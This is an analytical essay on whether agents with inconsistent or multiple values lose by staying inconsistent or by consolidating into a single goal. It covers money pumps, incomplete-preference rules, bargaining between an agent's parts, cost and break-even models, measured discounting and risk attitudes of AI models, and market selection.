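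Adopting a broader value doesn't always mean losing the narrower ones. A woman who loves her two children may campaign for better schools everywhere because that is a good way to help them. The broad goal is only a means, and she would drop it if it stopped helping her children. She loses something by her original values only if she forgets why she started and comes to care about schools instead. In other cases, there may have been nothing definite to lose. If a person's rule against lying never settled whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, a principle that settles it may be an improvement even by that person's old values.

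### Can an inconsistent agent lose anything?

Grace doubts whether a truly incoherent creature has any reason to reform, and this leads to a more basic objection. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will pay $2 for an apple, sell the apple for $1, and be content with both trades. But if an apple is worth the same to it as $1 and the same as $2, then $1 and $2 seem to be worth the same to it. We can repeat the argument for any two sums of money, and then for any two things that money can buy. If the agent is really indifferent between everything, becoming a single-goal optimizer can't make it worse off.

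This argument links the agent's indifferences together as if they were transitive, but they aren't. If you offer the agent a choice between $1 and $2, it takes the $2. People with a few inconsistent preferences don't behave as if nothing mattered to them, just as people with a few contradictory beliefs don't believe everything.

An inconsistent agent can also lose by every standard it has ever used. The patron of art and science would have lost this way by funding only science, because it would have given up more paintings per experiment than in any of its earlier trades. Whether pursuing a single goal is a loss is unclear only when the agent's own standards conflict on the question.

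## Can the agent stop the losses and keep its values?

An agent can stop losing money by becoming a single-goal optimizer, but it gives up much of what it values. If it has five equal goals with square-root returns, pursuing only one is as bad as losing 80% of its resources. Other remedies do less harm, and they differ in which losses they stop, how many resources they take to run, and how much of what the agent values they sacrifice.

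### Refusing to go round again

The simplest fix is the pizza diner's rule of never taking back anything already traded away. A money pump has to return the agent to something it used to own, so this rule stops the pump even if the agent's preferences stay circular. Refusing all trades would also work, but the agent would miss every good deal.

The rule limits the diner's loss but doesn't prevent it. The diner ends up with onion but still prefers mushroom, and so has paid a penny for a worse slice than the original. A loss that could have repeated forever now happens only once, which is roughly what the subjects in the arbitrage experiments achieved by learning from their mistakes.

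The rule can also block sensible trades. Someone who sold a bicycle while living next to their office shouldn't refuse to buy one after moving across town.

### Options the agent can't rank

An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money in a similar way, even if its preferences aren't circular. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley describes someone who prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor their long-lost wedding album to the other. If they were indifferent between the two, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

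A trader can try to exploit this gap with two offers to someone who owns the egg:

1. The trader offers the album for the egg. The owner prefers neither, and may accept.
2. The trader offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. The owner has no preference between the album and an egg that costs a dollar, and may accept again.

The owner then has the original egg and a dollar less. Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing any option that you consider worse than one you turned down earlier. The owner turned down the egg by accepting the album. The egg and a dollar less is worse than the egg alone, so the rule forbids the trade back. The owner keeps the album and, by their own preferences, has lost nothing.

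This rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule blocked one of the agent's last two options, and the other was even worse. Both would then be worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned it down.

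The proof fails for circular preferences. Suppose a diner prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. After swapping mushroom for pineapple, the diner would have to keep the pineapple despite preferring onion, because Thornley's rule forbids accepting onion when it is worse than the mushroom already given up.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that the rule makes choices depend on the past. For example, two people might each own a wedding album that they can swap for an egg by paying a dollar. One found the album in an attic, while the other got it by giving up an egg. They have the same preferences and options, but the rule allows only the first to make the swap. Gustafsson argues that the second has no reason to refuse, since keeping the egg for free is no longer possible and the egg minus a dollar isn't worse than anything still available. The arguments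 in his *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach matter to its choice. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this amounts to assuming that agents have no memory.

Gustafsson's objection is about whether the rule is rational. An agent that just wants to keep its dollar can follow the rule even if the rule is irrational, but it needs a record of what it has turned down. An AI agent that starts each session with no record of the last one can't follow the rule, so a trader could take its dollar by making the first offer in one session and the second in the next.

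### What the rule leaves alone

How well the rule protects an agent depends on how many of its options the agent can rank. The patron of art and science began with 11 paintings and 6 experiments. Its trades took it to 3 paintings and 8 experiments, then to 5 and 7, and finally to 8 and 6. If the patron ranks one collection above another only when it has more of one item and no fewer of the other, the rule blocks only the final trade and leaves the patron with 5 paintings and 7 experiments. Overall, the patron has given up six paintings for one experiment, although it never gave up more than four paintings per experiment in any single trade.

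A patron does better if it can give even a rough range for how many paintings an experiment is worth. Suppose it is sure the number is between two and five. Anywhere in that range, 11 paintings and 6 experiments are better than 5 and 7. The rule now stops the patron at 3 paintings and 8 experiments, so it has given up four paintings for each extra experiment, a rate it considers reasonable.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends the idea from single trades to whole plans. It starts with a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), under which the agent discards every option that is worse than another, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen adds that the agent must not pick a plan that was worse than another acceptable plan available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following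 this procedure never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

If several plans survive, the agent still has to pick one. People seem to face the same problem. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a two-stage procedure explains many human choices: people first shortlist the options that nothing else beats, then choose among them by some other criterion, often partly at random.

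John Wentworth, commenting on Petersen's post, objects that the procedure fills in the gaps immediately, since the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen also proves that some choices stay open even if the agent keeps discovering options it hadn't foreseen.

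The dispute matters most to researchers who hope that an AI with the right gaps in its preferences would let people shut it down. Wentworth's objection is less serious for an agent that wants to keep its values, because a person who behaves as if they had ranked the album above the egg can still value both.

But these rules can't fix a bad budget. The hospital that split its $6 million inconsistently saved 21 stroke patients and 18 transplant patients. If it can't compare the two kinds of patient, it has no reason to change, because saving more of one kind would mean saving fewer of the other. It could have saved five more people in total, but it can't call that an improvement without deciding how much each kind counts.

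### Agreements between the parts

One way to decide how much each value counts is to let the parts of the agent bargain. For example, a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon might have very different goals from the werewolf. If she keeps turning on a switch that the werewolf turns off again, both waste effort and neither gets what it wants. Both would do better by agreeing to become one agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

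She has a reason to compromise only while the werewolf can interfere with her plans. If she finds an easy cure, she can take it and ignore the werewolf's goals from then on. The agreement also has to bind both of them, like the one between the company's divisions, because whichever is in control could break it.

Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences can gain from similar contracts. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. The committee prefers one option to another only if some member gains and nobody loses, so its preferences have a gap wherever its members disagree.

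For example, suppose a university has a science dean and an art dean, and either can veto any change. Turning a studio into a laboratory would give the science dean 10 units of value and take 2 from the art dean. Turning the laboratory's parking lot into a sculpture garden would give the art dean 10 and take 2 from the science dean. Each dean vetoes the change that hurts them, so neither happens. If they had agreed to allow both, each would have gained 8.

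The deans can gain from an agreement even if only one of the changes will come up and they don't yet know which. With an even chance of each, both deans expect to gain

½ · 10 − ½ · 2 = 4

After they find out which change it is, one of them will want to back out, so this contract has to be binding too.

Petersen denies that the gaps force an agent to miss gains like these. An agent that compares whole plans would rule out rejecting both changes, because that is worse for both deans than accepting both. It might still accept only the laboratory, since no other plan is better for both deans. The agent can therefore avoid a sure loss without deciding how much art counts compared with science, though it has to decide that to choose between the remaining plans.

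### Fixed weights and shifting weights

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one part better off without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi proved a famous theorem about such policies. If two parts have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities:

*w*₁ · *U*₁ + *w*₂ · *U*₂

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the utilities of the parts, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ determine how much each part counts.

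To see why, we can plot each policy as a point on a graph, with one part's expected utility on each axis. The agent can choose between policies at random, so the possible points fill a shape with no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge, and each is the farthest point of the shape in some direction, which gives the weights.

With equal weights, the university approves any change that creates more value than it destroys, so it approves both the laboratory and the garden. It would also approve both with any ratio of weights between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. But if science counted six times as much as art, the university would approve the laboratory and reject the garden. The art dean would lose 2 units and get nothing in return, which is worse than having no contract. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights are right.

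It also assumes that the parts agree about the facts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what happens when they don't. In one of their examples, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to the one who was right about the color, each of them expects

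0.9 · 30 + 0.1 · 0 = 27

Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the color. Critch and Russell prove that no policy with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27. In their solution, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability they had assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1 in Alice's favor.

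This is a good deal for two people who each want cake for themselves, but a strange one for a single agent that holds both values. Two halves are worth 40 in total, while a whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it. So an agent that cares equally about Alice and Bob would do better to cut the cake in half, whatever its color.

The weights can also become very unequal. If the robot sees three independent results that each favor Alice by 9 to 1, her weight becomes 729 times Bob's. An agent could end up with almost a single goal under a contract that all its parts had accepted. If the parts share their evidence before they sign and this leads them to the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed. Critch and Russell assume that the disagreement persists even though each side knows what the other believes.

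### A consistent agent that still loses money

An agent can satisfy the axioms without changing its behavior. The forum post *One path to coherence* calls this conditionalization. The agent replaces its preferences about the state of the world with preferences about its own responses to each situation.

After conditionalization, the pizza diner no longer wants any particular topping. Instead, the diner wants to pay a penny when holding mushroom and offered pineapple, and wants to swap when holding pineapple and offered onion. A utility function can give the highest number to the response the diner wants in each situation, so the preferences are no longer circular. The seller still collects the pennies, and the agent, in the post's words, "secretly" likes "getting money pumped".

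The post suggests that this path would suit an AI trained only to predict. An ideal predictor already has such preferences, because it follows a consistent rule to turn inputs into predictions and has no preferences about what happens in the world as a result. People care about the world in too many connected ways for this path to suit them. To conditionalize one circular preference, a person might have to do the same to many others, and would probably dislike the result.

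Conditionalization is easy, but it stops none of the losses, and the diner gives up caring about pizza. An agent should therefore judge a repair by how much it still loses afterward, not just by whether a utility function fits its behavior.

### What consistency costs

A repair that stops the losses can take a lot of computation. If an agent has 40 offers to accept or decline, and the value of each doesn't depend on the others, it has 40 decisions to make. If the offers all affect each other, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to compare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara that an agent can calculate consistent choices in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility functions. For a large class of others it can't, and can only approximately maximize its utility.

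An agent can save computation by describing the world less precisely. Bales points out that maximizing expected utility becomes feasible if the agent distinguishes few enough states and actions, though it may then miss details that matter. Bales also suggests that an AI might be consistent only in the situations it is likely to meet, or only where others are most likely to exploit it. This would give it most of the protection of full consistency and leave more computation for other things.

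Forcing a simple decision rule to be consistent can also make its decisions worse. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of a shopper choosing between three cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

Of three cars, A is the safest, B is second, and C is the least safe, with one star. C costs $1,200 less than A, and B's price is between them, within $1,000 of each. A shopper who always takes the cheapest car, and looks at safety only to break ties, is consistent but buys C. A more sensible shopper ignores price differences under $1,000 and then compares safety. This shopper prefers A to B and B to C because of safety, but prefers C to A because of price, so the preferences are circular.

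Thorstad's sensible shopper could become consistent without becoming careless by giving each star a dollar value. If a star is worth $1,000, A ranks first, B second and C third. But the shopper then has to know what a star is worth and look up both figures for every car. That is easy for three cars with two features each, and much harder for hundreds of cars with dozens of features. Thorstad claims only that agents with limited time often have to choose between consistency and good decisions, and doesn't measure how often. An agent with more computing power should face this choice less often, at least if its decisions don't become more complicated.

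Consolidation takes the simpler shopper's approach further. A buyer who cares only about price saves effort by never looking at safety ratings, but no longer has a reason to want a safe car.

A repair can also go wrong if the agent sets the weights badly. Suppose an agent has two equally important goals and square-root returns. The table shows what happens if it gives one goal too much weight.

| Weight on the favored goal compared with the other | Share of resources it gets | Value kept |
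|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| Twice as large | 80% | 95% |
| Ten times as large | 99% | 77% |
| The other goal has no weight | 100% | 71% |

Even a tenfold mistake in the weights is better than consolidation. The agent can usually avoid a mistake that large by looking at its own past choices. If these imply that one goal matters between one and two times as much as another, a weight of 1.4 is off by a factor of at most about 1.4. With square-root returns, that loses a little over 1% of the value. An agent whose past choices are wildly inconsistent has more to lose from a repair, because those choices give it less guidance about the weights.

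### When is a single goal cheaper?

With square-root returns, consolidating around one goal is as bad as keeping all the goals but having only the share of resources that this goal would have received in the best split. Consolidating therefore beats a repair only if the repair uses up more than all the other goals would have received together. If the chosen goal would have received 90%, the repair would have to use up more than 10% of the agent's resources. With five equal goals, it would have to use up more than 80%. The threshold is lower if returns diminish more slowly. With a γ of 0.25, an agent that already puts 90% into one goal does better by consolidating if the repair uses up more than about 3.5%.

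But the agent may not need to remove every inconsistency. It can give each goal a fixed budget and forbid transfers between them. This takes hardly more thought than spending everything on one goal, and nobody can money-pump the agent by trading one goal against another. The patron with $10 million could give art and science $5 million each, which would pay for the studio, the academy and the observatory, its best possible choice. The hospital could give each ward $3 million and save 43 people, one fewer than with the best budget and nine more than if it treated only strokes.

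Fixed budgets don't always work this well. If the patron gave art $3 million and science $7 million, it could afford only the studio and the observatory, which would produce 3 paintings and 6 experiments and leave $4 million it couldn't use. At two paintings per experiment, this output is worth 15 paintings, slightly less than the 16 from funding only science. The patron could fix this by letting one budget borrow from the other, but it would then need a price for the loan.

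Both budgets and contracts fail if the parts won't respect them. This gives consolidation its best chance. When *n* equal divisions fight over a pot *V* in the lobbying contest described earlier, each is left with *V*/*n*² after paying for its lobbying. Judged by the company's original goals, the total value is then

*n* · (*V*/*n*²)^(1−γ) = *n*^(2γ−1) · *V*^(1−γ)

One division with no rivals produces *V*^(1−γ). If γ is 0.5, any number of fighting divisions produces the same value as that single division. If γ is 0.25, five fighting divisions produce less than half as much as one, so the company should close four of them. If γ is 0.75, the five produce more than twice as much as one, so the company should keep them all even though they waste 80% of the money.

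## How do the losses change with power and time?

Most losses from incoherence are small but recurring. An agent that loses 1% of its resources a year will have lost only about 2% after two years, but after 200 years it will have less than a seventh of what it could have had. An agent that becomes a single-goal optimizer gives up most of its value immediately and loses nothing after that. So if an agent can't otherwise get rid of its inconsistency and lasts long enough, becoming a single-goal optimizer could eventually leave it better off.

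### How long until consolidation pays?

A simple model gives a feel for the timescale. It is only an illustration, and its inputs don't describe any real agent.

Suppose an agent has *n* equally important goals and *R* units of resources. Each year it loses a fraction ε of whatever it has left, and after *T* years it spends the remainder as well as it can. Only the value it gets at that point counts. If it stays inconsistent, it has *R* · e^(−ε*T*) left at the end, so its value is

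*n*^γ · (*R* · e^(−ε*T*))^(1−γ)

If it consolidates at the start, it keeps all its resources but spends them on one goal, for a value of *R*^(1−γ). The two are equal when

*T* = γ · ln *n* / ((1−γ) · ε)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Before this time the agent does better by staying inconsistent, and after it the agent would have done better to consolidate. With five goals, the break-even times in years are:

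| γ | ε = 6% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 54 | 536 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 161 | 1,609 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 483 | 4,828 |
| 0.9 | 241 | 1,448 | 14,485 |

The 6% column uses the size of the typical inconsistency in the grocery study. That figure covers only the months in one cycle, so it isn't an estimate of ε.

With a γ of 0.5, the break-even time is how long the agent takes to lose 80% of its resources. A one-time loss would therefore have to exceed 80%, the share that the five divisions wasted on lobbying, to justify consolidating. An agent that loses 10% of its resources in one bad trade, and then learns to avoid such trades, has no reason to consolidate.

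The number of goals matters less than γ. At a γ of 0.5 and an ε of 1%, going from five goals to 100 raises the break-even time only from 161 years to 461. The break-even time can be much shorter if the goals are unequal. An agent that would already put 90% of its resources into one goal breaks even after about 11 years if it consolidates around that goal.

Economic growth makes no difference in this model. If the agent's resources grow by 5% a year whichever option it chooses, both totals grow by the same factor.

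### Adding a repair

Now suppose the agent can also repair its preferences. The repair uses up 10% of its resources, once, and the new trade-offs are slightly wrong by the agent's original values, which loses another 5% of the value. With a γ of 0.5, the agent keeps

0.95 · √0.9 ≈ 0.90

or 90% of the value, compared with 45% if it consolidates. At an ε of 1%, repair overtakes staying inconsistent after about 21 years. It beats consolidation however long the agent lasts, because neither option has any further losses.

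This depends on returns diminishing reasonably fast and on the repair working completely. If γ is below about 0.09, the agent loses so little by dropping four goals that consolidating beats this repair. If the repair leaves a loss of 0.1% a year, consolidating also overtakes it, but only after about 1,400 years.

An agent with no repair available may do better to wait for one than to consolidate. At an ε of 1%, ten more years of inconsistency reduce its final value by about 5%, while consolidating reduces it by 55%. A single-goal optimizer also won't want its old goals back if somebody later finds a repair. Even if the agent will last so long that consolidating is clearly better than staying inconsistent forever, it should wait ten years if the chance of finding a repair by then is more than about 5%, and consolidate only if none is found.

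### Counting the years in between

Most agents care about what happens along the way as well as the final result. A patron wants some paintings this year, not just a huge collection in 2190. Suppose the agent's resources, like a workshop, produce value every year, and that they shrink by a fraction ε each year. The inconsistent agent then does much better in the early years, and an agent that consolidates has to make up the difference later. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, this raises the break-even time from 161 years to about 380.

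Discounting, which means giving less weight to value the further away it is, raises it further:

| Yearly discount rate | Years until consolidation is ahead in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 380 |
| 0.2% | 480 |
| 0.4% | 1,270 |
| 0.5% | never |

Consolidation never gets ahead at 0.5% because its advantage comes so late that it counts for almost nothing. In general, if δ is the discount rate, there is a tipping point only when

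δ < (1−γ) · ε / (*n*^γ − 1)

With five goals and a γ of 0.5, the discount rate has to be below about 0.4 times ε. Repair is much less sensitive to discounting. When ε is 1%, the repair described above is worthwhile at any discount rate below about 4.6% a year.

These rates are low by ordinary standards. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper about paying AIs to cooperate with people, uses examples in which an AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. At that rate, consolidating would be worthwhile for an agent with five goals only if it were losing more than a fifth of its resources every year. The repair would be worthwhile at an ε of about 2%.

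Even an agent that cares equally about every year should discount the future if it might not survive. A 1% chance of being destroyed each year has the same effect as a 1% discount rate, because the agent can't produce value after it is destroyed. If destruction would also end the agent's influence on the world, this chance is enough to remove the tipping point at an ε of 1%. An agent that becomes powerful enough to be safe from destruction therefore has a longer future to consider, and more reason to worry about a small yearly loss.

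### Does a more powerful agent waste more?

The break-even time doesn't depend on the amount of resources, *R*. Under these assumptions, a shopkeeper and an empire that lose the same fraction each year should make the same choice. Power matters only if it changes one of the other inputs, and it could raise or lower ε.

A richer agent is a more attractive target for exploitation. Suppose an exploiter must spend $1 million to find a cycle in an agent's preferences, and can use the cycle to take 0.01% of the agent's resources. Exploiting an agent with $1 billion would yield only $100,000, so it wouldn't be worth the expense, but exploiting an agent with $100 billion would yield $10 million.

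A powerful agent may also make more decisions. An AI that trades 365 times as often as a human company, and loses the same fraction per trade, would reach the company's 161-year break-even point in 161 days. It would also have 365 times as many chances to notice the problem, so the faster losses matter only if it doesn't learn from them.

More intelligence can make consistency harder. Bales notes that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory than humans do. One explanation is that a more intelligent agent distinguishes more outcomes and so has more preferences to keep consistent. The number of sets of three outcomes that could form a cycle rises from 120 with ten outcomes to about 166 million with 1,000.

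Internal conflict may also become more wasteful as an agent gains power. Grace gives the example of a company that goes through three chief executives with different views of everything, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next. A week of textiles wastes little if each executive needs a year to build a factory, but if each can build one overnight, the company may keep building factories and tearing them down.

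But these conflicts may not last. A commenter on the forum post *Is strong coherence anti natural* expects the cooperating parts of a mind to win out over the rest. That would reduce the waste, but it could also amount to consolidation.

Other effects of power lower ε. An agent much more capable than others may face few who can exploit it, and an agent that already controls nearly everything has almost nobody to trade with. An AI surrounded by equally capable AIs might not get this protection.

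A powerful agent can also more easily afford to find and fix its own mistakes. A repair that costs $10 million takes 10% of the resources of an agent with $100 million, but only 0.1% for one with $10 billion. In the example above, that would cut the time until a repaired agent overtakes an inconsistent one from 21 years to about ten. So even if power makes an agent a better target for exploitation, the agent may gain more from being able to repair itself.

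Nobody has measured ε for any agent, so we don't know which of these effects is largest.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The formula so far assumes that γ stays the same however rich the agent becomes. Many real goals don't work like this. Someone who wants to be well fed gains a lot from the first $10 a day and almost nothing from the thousandth $10.

*Risk-Averse AIs* describes an agent like this, whose utility from a wealth of *w* dollars is

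1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

The first $100 yields a utility of 0.63, and no amount of money can raise it above 1. Forethought applies this to an agent's total wealth, but we can also use it for each goal separately. Suppose an agent has five goals of this kind and an ε of 1%, and counts only the value at the end:

| Starting resources | Value kept after consolidating | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 70% | 39 years |
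| $1,000 | 23% | 219 years |
| $10,000 | 20% | 450 years |
| $100,000 | 20% | 680 years |

The richer this agent is, the more it loses by consolidating. At $100 it can't do much for any of its five goals, so money taken from four of them does nearly as much good when spent on the fifth. At $10,000 it can almost completely satisfy all five, so extra money for one of them adds almost nothing. Waste hardly matters at that level, since the agent keeps 86% of the value even if it loses 90% of the money.

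The result reverses when goals are linear in resources, meaning that each extra dollar always adds the same value. In that case γ is 0, so the agent loses nothing by consolidating around its most important goal, but every dollar it wastes is a full loss, however rich it is.

An agent may well have goals of both kinds. Suppose four of its goals can be satisfied, as in the table, and the fifth is to plant trees, which is worth 1 for every $1,000 spent, without limit. The agent should spend about $230 on each of the first four goals, because beyond that point another dollar adds more value if spent on trees. It then gets 0.9 from each goal, or 3.6 in total, for about $920. If it dropped the four goals and spent the $920 on trees instead, it would get only 0.92. Dropping them is therefore as bad as losing about $2,680, whether the agent has $10,000 or $1 million.

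Consolidating around trees loses something worth $2,680, which is 27% of the resources of an agent with $10,000 and about 0.3% for an agent with $1 million. At an ε of 1%, consolidating pays off after 31 years for the poorer agent and after three months for the richer one. The richer agent would even prefer consolidating to a repair that used up 10% of its resources, because it would be spending $100,000 to save $2,680 of value. But it has a much cheaper repair available, which is to give each of the four goals a fixed budget of $230 and spend the rest on trees.

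### What do the rich want more of?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could all get a very good future, makes a similar argument about society. Someone who becomes millions of times richer soon runs out of useful things to buy for themselves, so they will spend nearly everything on the goal whose returns diminish most slowly. The essay also concludes that people whose values are easy to satisfy could get almost everything they want from a small fraction of all resources.

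It is hard to know in advance which goals will turn out to be linear. Altruistic goals are plausible candidates, since there are always more people to help, but other goals can be linear too. The essay gives the examples of someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or who collects galaxies for their own sake. It estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. So either their other goals are far from satisfied at a billion dollars, or they don't care much about helping others. Similarly, an agent that expects its small goals to be satisfied soon may find new ways to spend money on them.

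Power also changes how much pursuing one goal helps another. In the essay's example, someone who values pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want would both start by improving health, but they would pursue different plans if they had far more advanced technology. An agent that holds both values therefore loses less by dropping one while it is weak than after it becomes powerful.

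Sometimes the same resources can serve two goals almost fully. If one part of an agent values bliss and another values wisdom, it could create beings that are both very happy and very wise. Consolidating on bliss would then free up hardly any resources, since the wisdom required few of its own. Such overlap is less likely when both goals are linear and the best way to achieve each is very specific.

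### What do AI models' choices reveal?

Besides ε, the comparison depends on the discount rate, on γ, on how many goals the agent has, and on how much the agent gives up to make a repair. Nobody has measured all of these for any agent. For current AI models, there is some indirect evidence about the first two.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller sums now and larger sums later. Claude's and Gemini's answers implied that money a year away was worth about 37% less than money today. For people, the figure is about 83%. If a model with five goals and a γ of 0.5 really discounted everything by 37% a year, it would gain by consolidating into one goal only if it were otherwise losing about two thirds of its resources each year.

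But the questionnaire may not reveal a real preference. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the sums more widely, a small Qwen model that had to explain its reasoning chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In another test, models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later sum when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either order. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models' choices between sooner and later payments don't fit any normal pattern of discounting.

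Even Opus 4.7's steady answers don't help much, because someone who prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months could discount the future by anything up to about 18% a year. The tipping point depends on whether the rate is above or below 0.4%, which we can't determine from any question of this kind.

How an agent values gambles is evidence about its γ. If each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before, it should prefer a sure $10 to a coin flip for $20. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller amount for certain. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens. If diminishing returns explained all of this caution, its γ would be about 0.29, and with five goals and an ε of 1% it would break even after about 65 years. GPT-5.6 valued the gamble at about 9.5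 tokens, which the paper counts as risk-neutral. On the same assumption, its γ would be close to zero, and it would lose almost nothing by consolidating.

There are good reasons not to draw such a dramatic conclusion from a game with tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues say they didn't try to separate how much the models value a good from their risk preferences. They think newer models often just calculate each option's average payoff and choose the larger one, whatever the payoff is. The stakes are also tiny. A person with $1 million and a γ of 0.5 would be almost perfectly risk-neutral about a coin flip for $20, because neither result would noticeably change their wealth.

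Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models. Its valuation of the gamble changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or one at a time. In Buchanan and Foster's investment tests, every model required a higher return for taking more risk.

Developers may be able to choose how quickly an AI's returns diminish. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to match a written description of an agent for which extra money and computing power quickly lose their value. The target was the same curve as in *Risk-Averse AIs*. An agent with this curve takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. After training, the two Gemma models behaved almost as if the description were in their prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

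As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to choose immediate rewards over later ones. If an AI with several goals really came to value resources this way and to care less about the distant future, both changes would push its tipping point further away.

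## Would competition force the agent to consolidate?

Agents that keep their resources will come to control more of the world, even if an inconsistent agent may have good reasons to stay as it is. *One path to coherence* makes this argument about a population of agents that sometimes lose resources to preference cycles. None of them has to decide to reform, because the ones that lose less end up with more. An agent that satisfies the axioms only by making its preferences conditional on its circumstances falls behind just as fast.

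Suppose two rivals start out equal. One loses a fraction ε of its resources each year through incoherence, and the other loses nothing. After *T* years, the inconsistent rival's share of their combined resources is

e^(−ε*T*) / (1 + e^(−ε*T*))

With an ε of 1%, this gives:

| Years | Inconsistent rival's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 12% |
| 300 | 5% |

Economic growth can hide this decline. If both rivals would otherwise grow by 5% a year, the inconsistent one is still about 50 times richer after a century than it was at the start, although its share has fallen to 27%.

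In competition, only the difference between the rivals' rates of loss matters. If two rivals start with equal resources and both lose 1% a year, each still holds half of the total. A rival that repaired its preferences without consolidating would do as well as one that consolidated, provided both stopped losing resources. The argument therefore supports avoiding waste, but not adopting a single goal.

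### Do markets ruin irrational traders?

Economists have debated a similar argument since the 1950s. Milton Friedman argued that firms that happen to maximize their returns will prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources, even if no manager calculates the best policy. Lawrence Blume and David Easley call the general idea the market selection hypothesis, and they review the attempts to prove it in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008).

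Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal wealth and bet every day on a fair coin. Ana correctly thinks that heads has a 50% chance, while Ben thinks it has a 60% chance. Both save the same fraction of their wealth and divide their bets between heads and tails according to their beliefs. This simplifies an example in *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006). Each heads multiplies the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ana's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. After 50 heads and 50 tails, Ben's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 11.5%.

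Blume and Easley summarize a trader's prospects with a survival index:

*s* = ln β − Σ *p* · ln(*p* / *q*)

β is the trader's discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient trader. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where *p* is an outcome's true probability and *q* is the probability the trader gives it. This sum is zero for Ana and about 0.02 for Ben, so Ben's mistake acts like a loss rate of 2% a day. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing.

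Patience can make up for bad beliefs. If Ana's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, their indexes are about −0.051 and −0.041, so Ben drives Ana out of the market. An inconsistent agent could likewise make up for a small ε by spending a smaller share of its wealth than its rivals do.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that, in a standard model of asset markets, only traders with accurate beliefs survive if all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a wide class of economies. The extended result requires complete markets, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome, and a limit on the economy's total resources. Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect survival.

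These theorems have little bearing on inconsistent preferences, because every trader in them is consistent. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) states the hypothesis as a claim about competition "among expected utility maximizers". Ben loses money because he is wrong about the coin, and becoming a single-goal optimizer wouldn't correct his beliefs.

In a 2008 model by the economist Scott Condie, whether a competitive market eliminates traders who violate expected utility theory depends partly on whether the economy as a whole carries risk. These traders dislike unknown odds so much that they judge each investment by the worst probabilities they consider possible. They compete with expected utility maximizers whose beliefs are correct. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, the cautious traders can survive by holding safe portfolios. If it does carry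 risk, and the true odds are well within the range they consider possible, they do not survive.

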